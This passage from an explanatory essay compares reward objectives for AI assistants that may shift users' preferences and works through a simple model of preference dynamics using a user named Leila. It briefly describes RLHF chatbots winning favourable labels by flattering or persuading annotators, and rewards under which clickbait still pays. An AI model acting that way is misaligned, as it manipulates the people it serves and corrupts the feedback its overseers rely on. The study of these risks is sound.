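| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the AI | it rules out improving on that path |
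| Constrained real-time reward | those of the moment, provided the AI doesn't alter their course | it may allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | clickbait can still pay |
| Privileged reward | one set that somebody has picked as correct | somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | all the sets the person could come to have | inaction may be the only policy that passes |

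They compare standard RLHF for chatbots to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get favourable labels by flattering or persuading annotators.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires an outcome at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so in practice the rule would often recommend it. They would instead limit how far and how fast an assistant may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline. For Leila, the baseline could be a human writing tutor, who would also change her taste. They would also have the assistant keep a person's options open while their preferences are unstable, which here might mean always offering the full comment alongside the brief one. Somebody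 still has to set the limits and estimate how the tutor would have changed her preferences, and her labels contain no information about either.

An assistant can hold back a change as well as cause one. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the assistant keeps an estimate M of a user's value V and pulls the user towards it. If we leave out random variation and the influence of other people, the two change as follows:

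$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E - V_t)$$

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate, α is the strength of its pull, E is the value that best fits the user's circumstances, and w is the speed at which the user learns from experience. Suppose w is 0.1, and V and M are both 0 when a new job moves E to 1. Without an assistant (α = 0), Leila gets halfway to the new value in 7 steps. If α is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, she needs 41 steps, and if λ is 0.5, she needs 11. A low learning rate stops the assistant from storing Leila's choices on a tired day as a lasting preference, but in this model it also slows her adjustment.

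These values are only illustrative, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updates could make the system oscillate. They also assume that E is where the user ought to end up, so their model can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. If the change were harmful, the assistant's pull towards her earlier preferences could protect her.
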